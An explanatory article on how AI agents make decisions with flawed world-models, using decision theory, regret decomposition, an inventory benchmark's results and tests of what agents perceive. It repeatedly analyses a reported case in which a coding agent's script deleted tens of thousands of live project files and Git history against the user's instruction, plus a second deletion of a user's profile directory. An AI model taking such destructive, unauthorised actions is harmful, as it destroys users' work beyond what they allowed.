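# How AI agents choose when their picture of the world is imperfect: modelling, testing and predicting their decisions

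## Agents, learned world-models and the choice they face

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Agents in use in 2026 write and run software, browse the web, move objects with robot arms and play games. None of them observes its whole situation. Each relies on a world-model, which is whatever in the agent lets it predict the results of its actions. This model is learned from data and is partly wrong. Time and computing power are also limited, so the agent cannot examine every option. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists share a vocabulary for decisions under these limits, and anyone who wants to explain or predict an agent's actions will need it.

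In a reported case from September 2026, a developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. The agent completed ten of the eleven repair jobs without trouble. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the test copy of the project.

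Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, retells what happened next from the developer's analysis. The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that would delete the old mirror. That mirror contained 614 directory junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to, but left the junctions in place. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files in 103 seconds, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218, by the developer's calculation, to the live project. The script also deleted files in the folder where Git, the version-control program, keeps the project's history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. The script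 had finished by the time the agent wrote to the developer that it had broken something.

All of this comes from one Reddit post, which has since been deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* put "allegedly" in its headline, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The mechanism is less doubtful than the scale, because any script that deletes folders recursively and follows links can cause this kind of loss.

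### The basic terms

The usual formal description of an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses it as a common frame for control, reinforcement learning and world-modelling. The *state* is the actual condition of the environment. For a coding agent, that includes everything on the disk and where every junction leads. An *observation* is the part of this that reaches the agent, such as the text a command returns. When the agent takes an *action*, the next state depends only on the current state and that action, and the agent receives a new observation. The *history* is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A *policy* is the rule that maps the history and the task to an action or to probabilities of actions.

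A *belief* is a probability that the agent's world-model assigns to a state or an outcome. Zhu gives the textbook way to keep beliefs up to date when an agent knows exactly how its world works. The agent first carries its old belief forward, asking how likely each state is now, given its last action. It then reweights each state by how probable the newest observation would be if that state were the true one:

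p(sₜ | hₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | sₜ) × p(sₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where s is the state, o the observation, a the action and h the history. Suppose an agent begins with a 0.001 chance that a certain folder is a junction, then lists the directory with a tool that shows junctions as ordinary folders. The listing would look the same in either case, so the belief after looking is still 0.001. The agent has gathered an observation and learned nothing about the one fact that matters. Agents in the field have a further problem, since they do not know exactly how their world works. Learned approximations stand in for the true probabilities in the formula, and the result can be both confident and wrong.

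*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, judged by the agent's goal. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with their probabilities as weights:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s)

where V(s) is the utility of outcome s and the sum runs over all the outcomes that might follow. Nothing in the definition requires an agent to perform this sum. A policy can pick the action with the highest expected utility without any calculation that resembles the formula, and it can also go through the motions of the calculation and pick something else.

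Levine (2026) argues in *Math for AI Safety* that ascribing beliefs and goals to AI agents helps to describe and predict what they do. Some readers will object to describing any software this way, and Levine accepts the objection for calculators and compilers, where any goal belongs to the human operator. But Levine notes that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine also describes a pizza-delivery drone with a harmless goal and a map that labels a highway as the delivery address. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic, which an observer could have predicted only by knowing the map as well as the goal. This argument justifies ascribing beliefs to an agent only when they improve the observer's predictions, and it leaves open whether the drone has conscious experience.

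### Explicit and implicit world-models

Zhu notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, from video generators to action policies. For explaining a decision, the useful distinction is between models that an engineer can consult separately and models that exist only inside the policy.

An explicit world-model is a learned simulator that takes the history and a candidate action and predicts what the agent would observe next. Some such models predict the next camera image. Others compress the history into a short list of numbers and predict how those numbers will change, which takes less computation. A planner can then try out actions in the simulator before the agent acts. In model predictive control, a long-established method, the agent plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. Some game-playing agents work similarly. DeepMind's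 MuZero learned its own model of Go, chess and Atari games without being given the rules, and used that model to search for good moves. With such agents, an engineer can feed in an action the agent never took and see what result the model predicts.

Many robots have no such component. Zhu's examples are RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA, robot policies that learn from demonstrations by *behaviour cloning*, which raises the probability of whatever action the demonstrator took in a given situation. This training does not require the system to forecast anything, and whatever it learns about consequences is implicit in its choice of actions. A known weakness is that the robot trains on histories produced by the demonstrators but in use meets histories produced by its own actions. A small error can therefore carry it into situations that the demonstrations hardly covered, where it errs again. To tell which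 kind of world-model a robot has, one has to look at how that particular system chooses its actions.

Language-model agents, which include today's coding and web-browsing agents, have mostly implicit world-models. Their basic training is to predict the next piece of text, and much of that text describes actions and their results. In a log of someone's work at a computer terminal, for example, a model practises forecasting consequences when it predicts the output of a command, and choosing actions when it predicts the next command. Zhu cautiously concludes that text prediction may give a model an implicit representation of the world, which training through interaction can strengthen. There is also a proof that agents able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a world-model of some kind. But it will not be a separate part of the agent. The expectations of a coding agent like the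 one in the September case are in the same network weights that produce its next command, so the developer had no separate simulator of the disk to query about the clean-up script.

### The options an agent considers

An agent has to think of actions as well as predict their outcomes, since it can evaluate only the actions that occur to it. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon built this limit into the theory of choice in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He was criticizing the "economic man" of economic theory, who knows nearly everything relevant, has stable preferences and can compute which option best satisfies them. Simon wanted a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have.

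Simon's model starts with the set of all actions open to the organism and marks off the subset that the organism "considers" or "perceives". It also includes the possible outcomes, a pay-off for each outcome, and information about which outcomes may follow each action, in the best case with probabilities. An organism may maximise expected pay-off over the full set or only over the subset it considers, and the two can give different answers. Simon's chess example shows how small the considered part can be. He roughly estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for clearly winning positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two test positions.

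The subset can also grow. In Simon's account, an organism that finds nothing satisfactory among the actions it is considering may search for more. The paper is best known for a related idea, later named satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. The converse matters more for coding agents. An agent that already has an attractive option, such as "delete the old copy", has little reason to look for another.

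Simon said less about mistaken expectations. He mentioned that actual outcomes may differ from perceived ones, but he set the distinction aside "for the moment", and his expected-value rule takes the probabilities as known. He returned to the matter only in the conclusion, where he observed that an organism's simplifications "introduce discrepancies between the simplified model and the reality". An account of AI agents has to distinguish throughout between the actual probability of an outcome and the probability the agent gives it.

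It also has to allow for a case that Simon's subset excludes: a language-model agent can consider an action that is not open to it, such as calling a tool that nobody has installed. The opposite mismatch arises when an agent is permitted to do more than it considers. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files its commands can touch, but Antipov points out that the built-in version does not run on Windows without WSL2, a layer for running Linux inside Windows. Without such a barrier, destroying the live project is open to the agent whether or not the agent considers it.

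### The cleanup example

A simplified version of the September case puts numbers on this. An agent has to clear away a folder that either holds a copy, which is safe to delete, or links to the originals. The agent can delete the folder at once, inspect it first, or do nothing. In this example, inspection always reveals which kind of folder it is, and the agent then deletes a copy or leaves a link alone. Inspecting takes 2 off the pay-off in either case. The pay-offs are invented, and the last column is for an agent that puts the chance of a link at 0.001.

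| Action | Folder is a copy | Folder links to the originals | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −1000 | 8.99 |
| Inspect first | +8 | −2 | 7.99 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent deletes, which is the best choice given what it believes. If the agent gives probability p to a link, deleting is worth 10(1 − p) − 1000p = 10 − 1010p, and inspecting is worth 8(1 − p) − 2p = 8 − 10p. The two are equal when 1000p = 2, so deleting is better only when p is below 0.002. The threshold is this low because inspecting a harmless copy loses only 2 points, while inspecting a link saves 998.

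A small difference in belief near this threshold changes what the agent should do. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.001 to the folder not being a copy should delete it, and one that assigns 0.003 should inspect it, yet both would describe the folder as almost certainly a copy. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing the agent's belief to within a fraction of a percentage point.

Which of the available options the agent considers matters as much. If inspecting never occurs to it, the agent compares deleting only with doing nothing, and it prefers deleting whenever 10 − 1010p is above zero, that is, for any p below about 0.0099. It will therefore delete at a risk almost five times as high, even though its beliefs and goal have not changed.

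The published accounts do not settle what went wrong in the real case. InternetUA and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* both describe an agent that failed to recognise the junctions as links. That fits an agent that never thought of checking. It fits equally well an agent that thought of it and judged a link too unlikely to bother with, or one that knew about junctions and wrongly expected its script to skip them. In general a choice can go wrong in four places:

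1. The options. The agent does not consider the best action open to it. With a 0.005 chance of a link, inspecting is worth 7.95 and deleting 4.95, but an agent that has not thought of inspecting will delete.
2. The beliefs. The agent considers all three actions and weighs them correctly, but with the wrong probability. If one such folder in ten is really a link, deleting is worth −91 on average and inspecting 7, and an agent that believes 0.001 still deletes.
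3. The computation. The options and beliefs are in order, and the agent takes a shortcut in combining them. One common shortcut is to treat the likeliest state as if it were certain. An agent that does this compares 10 with 8 and deletes at any probability of a link below one half.
4. The step from belief to act. The agent's own beliefs favour inspecting, and it deletes anyway, or it types a command other than the one it had settled on. A slip of this sort may lie behind the case in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, where the agent's reply was "Sorry, typo". But Tom's Hardware also reported that the agent had taken the user's home directory for a temporary backup, and that would be a false belief.

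## Which standard of optimal action to measure against

How badly an agent chose depends on what it should have done instead, which in turn depends on how much the comparison assumes the agent could know. Someone who knew where every junction led would not have run the script that, by the developer's account, destroyed the live project. A careful reasoner who had seen only the agent's directory listing might have run it, or might have checked first. The agent itself may have chosen the best action given its own beliefs. Decision theory can identify the best action in each case once someone supplies the inputs.

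### What the textbook theory takes as given

The inputs are the same as in the cleanup table: a list of options, a list of possible states, a probability for each state and a utility for each combination of option and state. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* gave the theory its standard form, illustrated it with a problem that has the same structure. Jeffrey retells it in *Savage's Omelet*. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and you have to decide what to do with a sixth. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking a bad egg into the bowl would spoil the other five, while using the saucer only means some extra washing-up.

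Savage proved that if a person's choices among gambles obey his consistency axioms, that person chooses as though maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Binmore (2017) stresses that the axioms don't require those probabilities to be accurate. His character Alice feels lucky at the roulette table and bets accordingly. Her bets can obey every axiom and still imply probabilities that differ from the wheel's real ones. Likewise, an agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms while putting the chance of a link at 0.001 when it is really 0.01.

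Savage also restricted the theory to what he called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds*, another paper by Binmore, explains the restriction with two proverbs that Savage quoted: in a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world there are bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. Binmore reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world.

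The reason is how people arrive at consistent probabilities. On Binmore's reading, they start with gut feelings, ask what they would believe if this or that turned out to be true, find that some of the answers clash, and revise them until they fit. Savage did this himself when he learned that his answers to the economist Maurice Allais's test questions were inconsistent. But only someone who can consider every piece of information that might arrive can finish this process. Anyone else may meet an event whose implications they never worked out, and then it can be reasonable to rethink the problem instead of mechanically updating the old probabilities.

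Binmore makes exceptions for games, which are small worlds almost by definition, and for statistical work whose starting probabilities have worked well in similar cases. The exception for games covers much AI agent testing, because whoever writes a simulator knows all its states and probabilities. It does not extend to a coding agent working on a stranger's computer, where every input to the theory is open to doubt.

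A language-model agent can type any command, and nobody has a list of the ones it considers. It is also unclear what should count as an option. Mullen (2018), a doctoral thesis, argues that a person's options are typically the decisions they are certain they can make. The coding agent could be certain of issuing a delete command but not of deleting only the old mirror, so on Mullen's account "delete only the mirror" was not one of its options.

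The list of states may also have gaps. As *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) explains, the standard theory defines utility over a specified set of consequences, but real decision-makers can meet an event they had not imagined. For example, an agent whose world-model treats every folder as an ordinary folder has no column for links in its table. It assigns no probability to a link, not even a low one, so reweighting its existing columns cannot add the missing one.

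Assigning probabilities to the states is difficult even when the list of states is complete. Savage's theorem recovers probabilities from consistent choices, but a language model may choose differently when someone rewords the prompt. No single probability then accounts for both choices.

Users give instructions in words and seldom assign numerical utilities to outcomes. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) advises an analyst who does not know the utility function to see what follows from a whole class of them. In the cleanup example, let the loss from destroying the originals be an unknown L instead of 1,000. Deleting is then better than inspecting only when the chance of a link is below 2/L. If one folder in a hundred is a link, the agent should inspect whenever L is above 200, which means that losing the originals is more than twenty times as bad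 as a successful clean-up is good. So a developer who does not know whether the project is worth 500 points or 5,000 can still conclude that the agent should have inspected.

The theory also assumes that the calculation itself takes no time or computation. An agent that cannot carry out the calculation faces the question in the title of Abram Demski's 2020 post, *What does it mean to apply decision theory?* LessWrong's reference entry *Bounded Rationality*, whose definition Demski mostly wrote, describes bounded rationality as a kind of rationality that aims to explain why a way of choosing is "in some sense the best a bounded agent can do". An analyst who follows this definition will ask how much time and computation the full calculation would have taken before calling a shortcut irrational. An essay on the website Edge recommends a separate standard for such judgments, bounded optimality,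 because ideal calculation can take longer than the situation allows.

*Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* argues that in a large world there may be no optimal response to find. A manufacturer of tin cans can safely claim that no other design uses less tin, but the designer of an aircraft's flight control system cannot make a comparable claim because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain. For an AI agent, "optimal" therefore always means optimal in some model of the problem, and that model has to be written down before anyone can check whether an action is optimal.

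### Three standards and the loss against each

The model is explicit in the cleanup example. Suppose one such folder in a hundred is really a link, but the agent believes it is one in a thousand. The pay-offs are the same as before.

| Standard | What the chooser goes by | Best action | Average pay-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-information optimum | The true state of each folder | Delete copies, leave links alone | 9.9 |
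| Same-information optimum | The agent's observations and the true link rate | Inspect | 7.9 |
| Subjective optimum | The agent's own belief of 0.001 | Delete | −0.1 |

The *full-information optimum* is the best action for someone who knows the true state. In every hundred folders, that person gains 10 on each of the 99 copies and 0 on the single link, an average of 9.9. The *same-information optimum* is the best action for an ideal reasoner who has only the agent's observations. Inspecting is best, at 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 2 = 7.9, while deleting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1. The *subjective optimum* is the best action by the agent's own beliefs. Here that is deleting, which the agent expects to be worth 8.99 but which averages −0.1, slightly less than doing nothing.

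*Regret* is the value that the chosen action loses against a stated optimum. The deleting agent's regret against full information is 9.9 − (−0.1) = 10.0. The middle row of the table shows the two parts of this loss. The agent loses 2.0 because nobody could tell copies from links without giving up some value to look, and 8.0 because its belief is wrong.

Now take an agent that correctly believes 0.01 and deletes anyway. It too averages −0.1, and it too loses 8.0 against the same-information optimum. But its own belief favours inspecting, so better information about link rates would not help it. The fault is in the step from belief to act. The *belief-action gap* is the value lost in that step, and a general formula keeps it apart from the other losses:

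V(full) − V(act) = [V(full) − V(same)] + [V(same) − V(subjective)] + [V(subjective) − V(act)]

Each V is an average pay-off calculated with the true probabilities. The brackets give, in order, the losses from missing information, from wrong belief and from not acting on belief. Four agents with different beliefs and actions illustrate how these losses combine.

| Belief in a link | Action | Missing information | Wrong belief | Belief-action gap | Total regret |
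|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Delete | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | Delete | 2.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.005 | Delete | 2.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.001 | Inspect | 2.0 | 8.0 | −8.0 | 2.0 |

The agent that believes 0.005 is wrong by half, but the error does no harm because any belief above 0.002 already favours inspecting. A false belief does harm only when it changes which action looks best. In the last row, the agent's false belief favours deleting, but the agent fails to act on that belief and comes out 8.0 ahead. Because the two faults cancel, a test that scored only results would rate this agent as faultless.

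Which standard to use depends on the purpose. The subjective optimum is the natural starting point for predicting what an agent will do next, since an agent acts on its own picture of the folder even when that picture is wrong. The same-information optimum is the right standard for judging an agent or comparing two of them, because an agent could reach it through better reasoning alone. The full-information optimum is a poor basis for blame, but it can be used to measure the value of information. In this example, a directory tool that marked links without deducting any points would raise the best achievable average from 7.9 to 9.9, so the tool is worth up to 2 points per folder to a developer.

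All these figures are averages over many folders. In 99 cases out of 100 the reckless agent gets 10 and the careful one gets 8, so a reviewer who sees only a few outcomes will usually prefer the wrong agent.

The same-information standard also assumes a starting view of how common links are, which an ideal reasoner needs to turn observations into probabilities. The table gives it the true rate. Holding the agent to that rate is fair if it met thousands of such folders in training. If nothing in its experience indicated how common links are, some of the 8.0 should be attributed to missing information. The ideal reasoner need not know the exact rate to make the same choice. If it thought 0.001 and 0.01 equally likely, it would act on their average, 0.0055, and would still inspect.

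The list of options needs the same care. An agent may correctly believe the probability is 0.01 and act on that belief, but never think of inspecting. It will then compare −0.1 with 0 and do nothing, losing 7.9 against the same-information optimum.

### A supply task with a same-information reference

Splitting regret in this way is harder when an agent makes a long series of decisions and nobody can calculate the ideal by hand. Many benchmarks avoid the difficulty by using a full-information standard. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) gives two examples. RetailBench, a simulated supermarket, compares agents with a rule that reads hidden fields of the simulator, and AIM-Bench, a set of inventory tasks, uses an optimum worked out after the demand is known. An agent's shortfall in such tests combines the effects of missing information it could not have had with the effects of its own poor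 decisions. Deb and Krishnan built STOCKTAKE to separate the two.

The agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and has to keep total cost down. Customers want about 20 units a week. Sea freight through the Suez Canal has a base price of $4 a unit and takes about three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit, arrives the next week and carries at most 20 units. Every unit of unmet demand costs $20, and every unit in the warehouse or in transit costs $1 a week. The agent can also fix the freight rate for some weeks ahead, pay to have a delivery inspected, or buy a report on the canal or a supplier. The agent has to write down its reasons before each weekly decision takes effect, so every run produces 26 statements of what it thought was happening.

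The agent cannot see six processes that drive the cost: the level of demand, the reliability of the cheapest supplier, the freight market, congestion at the destination port, the quality of incoming batches and the state of the canal. Each moves at random between normal and stressed conditions. The agent sees only indirect signs of them on a weekly dashboard. Many of these signs are noisy, the supplier's scorecard is always one grade too high, and canal traffic falls by the same amount in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure. The agent's actions don't affect the hidden conditions, so a single starting number, the seed, fixes all 26 weeks of events in advance, and every policy run on the same seed faces the same shocks.

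This design makes the ideal beliefs computable because the six processes do not influence one another. The reference policy can track each process with its own Bayes filter, which applies the updating formula from the previous section week by week, using the same dashboard as the agent. The policy then draws about 200 possible futures from its beliefs, tests a short list of orders and precautions against all of them, and picks the cheapest option. Deb and Krishnan average 20 runs of this policy for each seed.

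They also need a floor, and for that they use a stock rule that ignores every symptom. Each week it tops up the stock, counting units already on order, to a fixed level:

S = μL + zσ√L

Here μ is average weekly demand (20 units), σ its standard deviation (4), L the number of weeks to cover (4) and z a safety factor (about 1.67), which gives about 93 units. The agent's score places its cost between the two references:

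skill = (cost of floor − cost of agent) / (cost of floor − cost of reference)

On seed 1 the floor, a rule that doesn't use symptoms, spent $9,101, the reference spent $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Sonnet 5 therefore spent $562 less than the floor and the reference $2,169 less, which gives Sonnet 5 a skill of 562 / 2,169, or 0.26.

Four models each ran on fifty seeds in July 2026. A smaller language model read the reasons they gave each week and recorded which hidden problems they named. The skill averages exclude one seed because the floor did better on it than the reference.

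| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average delay (weeks) | Average skill | Seeds on which it beat the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four noticed most of the trouble, usually in the week it began, and the two with the worst scores noticed it slightly sooner than the other two. DeepSeek's average skill was below zero because some very expensive runs pulled it down, but its median was 0.15, so in a typical run it did a little better than the floor.

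The written reasons show agents correctly identifying problems but reacting too little or too much. On seed 1, Claude Sonnet 5 identified port congestion in week 16 and skipped its sea order. By week 22, its warehouse had been empty for two weeks. It still ordered nothing, giving as its reason that 104 units were already in transit, although those units were held up by the congestion it had described. Each of the four weeks without stock cost it between $660 and $823, while the reference kept placing modest orders that arrived once the port cleared. On seed 25, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by fixing its freight rate for four weeks, flying in extra units and ordering 80 more, with 117 already on the way. The run ended with a skill of −1.45.

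A model can err in different directions at different times. Claude Sonnet 5 finished below the floor on nine seeds, and on each it spent more on air freight than its entire excess over the floor. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so it was overpaying to fix real problems.

### How well the design separates belief from action

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail at this task mostly when choosing actions rather than when working out the hidden state. The detection figures show that the models could name a problem. But choosing an order also requires estimating how long the problem will last and how much it will cost, and the grader scored neither estimate.

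The reference has a large advantage on that point because its filters use the simulator's true parameters, including the 85 per cent chance that a congested port stays congested from one week to the next, up to a limit of eight weeks. The models learn from their prompt that congestion holds arrivals for a week, but not how long congestion tends to last. When Claude Sonnet 5 skipped its order in week 16, it wrote that it would look again "once conditions hopefully ease". An agent that expects congestion to end soon, and the units in transit to arrive on time, may be acting consistently with its beliefs when it orders nothing. The loss would then come from a wrong belief about duration, much as the deleting agent in the cleanup example loses 8.0 through a wrong belief about links. Deb and Krishnan disclose the difference in parameters and describe a skill of 1 as optimal "given the true model",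 but not all of the shortfall below 1 can count as a belief-action gap.

Results below the floor are harder to explain by missing information. The stock rule uses a few ordinary figures about demand and costs, and the prompt gives the models most of them. An ideal reasoner with only a vague idea of the hidden processes could always fall back on such a rule, so it should not do worse than the rule on average. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse, which is good evidence that they used their information badly at some step.

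An agent's failure to take a precaution is weaker evidence of a mistake, because the precaution may cost more than it saves. GPT-5.4 ordered no inspections in 63 per cent of the seeds that had quality failures, which Deb and Krishnan count as under-reaction. Given the benchmark's prices, GPT-5.4 may have been right. At the worst defect rate, 6 per cent, a delivery of 20 units contains 1.2 defective ones on average, and an inspection recovers about 70 per cent of those. Each recovered unit saves $15 in rework and at most $20 in missed sales, so the expected saving is at most about $29, while an inspection costs $40. Even at that defect rate, an inspection could save more than it costs only if the delivery had more than about 27 units.

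Deb and Krishnan also report how often a week ended in a shortage even though the agent had named a real problem that week. The rate was between 24 and 34 per cent overall, and between 34 and 43 per cent on the seeds with long port congestion. Severe weeks are both easier to notice and harder to get through, so this rate does not directly measure the belief-action gap. For Claude Sonnet 5, shortages followed in 34 per cent of the stressed weeks it diagnosed and in 19 per cent of those it missed, and the other three models show the same pattern. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. For both reasons, Deb and Krishnan do not rank the models by this rate. The two cheapest models did no better on it than the two most expensive.

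The reference is not a true optimum either. It considers only a short menu of actions and never buys a report, and agents beat its average cost in 33 of 196 scored runs. These restrictions make the models' shortfall look smaller than it is, but the reference also knows the true parameters, which makes the shortfall look larger. The published results do not show which effect is stronger.

Each model ran only once on each seed, so a score on a single seed may be largely due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.85 between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro over 49 seeds, but it could explain the gap of 0.13 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Which of those two did better also depended on the kind of problem. Claude Sonnet 5 did better where a long port blockage overlapped with rising demand, and GPT-5.4 did better where three or more problems coincided. Repeated runs would show how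 much of these differences is noise. To separate wrong beliefs from failures to act on them, one could give the models the same transition probabilities as the filters, or give the filters only the information in the prompt.

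## Finding out which options and facts the agent perceives

Deb and Krishnan knew what their models had seen because the simulator showed each of them the same dashboard. A developer reconstructing a deployed agent's decision often doesn't know what the agent saw. If an agent in the cleanup example deleted the folder when it should have inspected it, it may not have noticed that inspecting was an option. It may have noticed, but run the first command that would do the job without comparing the two. Or it may have compared them properly, but misread the directory listing and mistaken a link for an ordinary folder. A reminder to inspect helps an agent that never thought of it, and a tool that marks links helps one that misread the listing. Neither helps much if the agent knew the option and the facts but skipped the comparison.

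### Unawareness and consideration sets

In economics, an agent is *unaware* of a possibility when it has no conception of it, like the agent whose table had no column for links. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) describes a common construction: alongside the full set of states there is a smaller space of which the agent is aware, and the agent can reason only about what lies inside it. In a simple version, the agent sorts the states into groups and cannot conceive of any difference within a group. Then:

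the agent is aware of event E if and only if E is a union of some of its groups

An agent that can conceive only of "a folder" puts copies and links in a single group. It can entertain neither "this folder is a link" nor "this folder is not a link", because each describes only part of that group. In *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024), an agent unaware of a statement is also unaware of its negation, and awareness means having a yes-or-no question available. This distinguishes unawareness from zero probability, since an agent that gives "link" probability zero gives "not a link" probability one, whereas an unaware agent has no probability for either.

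It is hard to test whether an agent is unaware of something, because the test itself can make the agent aware of it. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) discusses models in which learning of one event makes the agent aware of possibilities it had missed. A pointed question can do the same to a language model. The model has probably seen Windows junctions many times in training but isn't considering them during this run, and asking "could this folder be a link?" prompts it to do so. A tester should therefore begin with open questions, such as "what might go wrong?", and put the pointed ones to a separate copy of the agent.

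For options, the corresponding idea is the *consideration set*. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) describes choosers who pick the best option from a subset of the menu, while an outsider cannot observe the subset. If S is the menu and Γ(S) the part of it that the agent considers, the choice is:

c(S) = the option in Γ(S) with the highest expected utility, where Γ(S) ⊆ S

This is Simon's considered subset in modern notation. Random versions give each possible subset a probability. Suppose an agent's beliefs favour inspecting the folder, but inspecting enters its consideration set in only three runs out of ten. It will delete in the other seven, and someone who sees only the choices may conclude that it usually prefers deleting. If attention takes time or computation, an agent may even be right to leave some options unexamined.

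Economists disagree about how such sets form. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) covers several proposed rules, including one in which an option's chance of being noticed does not depend on what else is on the menu. Choices from a single menu can rarely show which rule is right. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) proposes a test that needs choices from several menus. Economists have to find such variation in their data, but a developer can produce it by rerunning the agent with different menus.

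### How to test what an agent perceives

Anyone who can record an agent's input and rerun the agent on it can run the tests below. Each test should be repeated many times, since most agents choose partly at random.

| Test | Result to look for | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Log the exact input | The option or fact is absent or cut off | The agent could not have noticed it there |
| Shuffle the order | The choice follows the slot, not the item | The agent does not weigh the options evenly |
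| Add an option by name | The agent switches to it | The option had not come to its notice |
| Remove an option it did not choose | The choice changes | The agent had considered that option |
| Reword or reformat the same facts | The choice changes | The agent misreads one version, or the wording itself sways it |
| Ask for a list of options before the choice | The best option is missing | The option did not come to its notice |

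The log has to record what the agent received, which may be much less than what was on the screen or disk. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the web agents received page code only for the visible part of a page, so an agent that never scrolled did not receive a rating further down.

Shuffling works best when the tester shows every pair of options in both orders and counts the pairs in which the agent picks the same position both times. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports this count for 27 runs in which language models chose between two texts. Order decided 40 per cent of the pairs in the median run, 8 per cent in the lowest and 84 per cent in the highest. Averaging over both orders can hide this effect. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) point out in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that an agent that always takes the first product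 will choose each product half the time, which looks like indifference.

Removing an option that an agent had ignored should not change its choice, so if the choice does change, the agent had probably considered that option. This inference assumes that removing an ignored option does not redirect the agent's attention to the others. Adding an option has a different weakness, because naming the option in the prompt may suggest that it is recommended. A tester can check for this by adding a poor option in the same words and seeing whether the agent chooses that too.

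When a new wording changes the choice, the tester still has to find out whether the agent misread anything. Buecheler and colleagues showed GPT-4o pairs of matched products, one with the line "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with the equivalent "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the first wording 72 per cent of the time. It chose the two equally often only when that product cost about 22 per cent more. Changing a percentage into a fraction had no effect. If the model can state each product's return rate correctly, misreading is an unlikely explanation and the wording itself affects the choice.

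Asking an agent to list its options before it acts may change its decision, so this should be done in separate runs and compared with the agent's ordinary choices. Suppose an agent often deletes folders without inspecting them. If it starts inspecting them only when it has to list its options first, it probably didn't consider inspecting in the ordinary runs. If it lists inspecting as an option but deletes folders as often as before, the problem is in how it weighs its options or in the beliefs it uses to weigh them.

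### Position effects in shopping agents

Online shopping has become the main testing ground for these methods, because an experimenter can move a product on the page without changing anything else about it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, as well as labels such as "Sponsored". They then used a statistical model of the agents' choices to estimate the effect of each feature separately.

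Position affected the choices of all three models in the main experiment, but in different ways. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5 per cent of the time in the bottom right corner, it chose the same product about five times as often in the second or third place of the top row. Moving the product to the top left corner produced only about half that gain. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash it offset a 17 per cent increase.

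Allouah and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the added instruction "Do not be influenced by the position of the product." In a further version, they also told the agent that the user was price-sensitive. The table gives the factor by which being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen, calculated from their published estimates.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore position | Also told that the user is price-sensitive |
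|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

A factor of 3.5 would raise a product's share from 10 to about 28 per cent. Allouah and colleagues report that the instruction made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. For Claude, however, the drop is about three times its standard error, so the instruction probably helped a little, though most of the effect remained. The prompt also required each model to explain how every product performed before choosing, so a written review of the options does not remove the effect.

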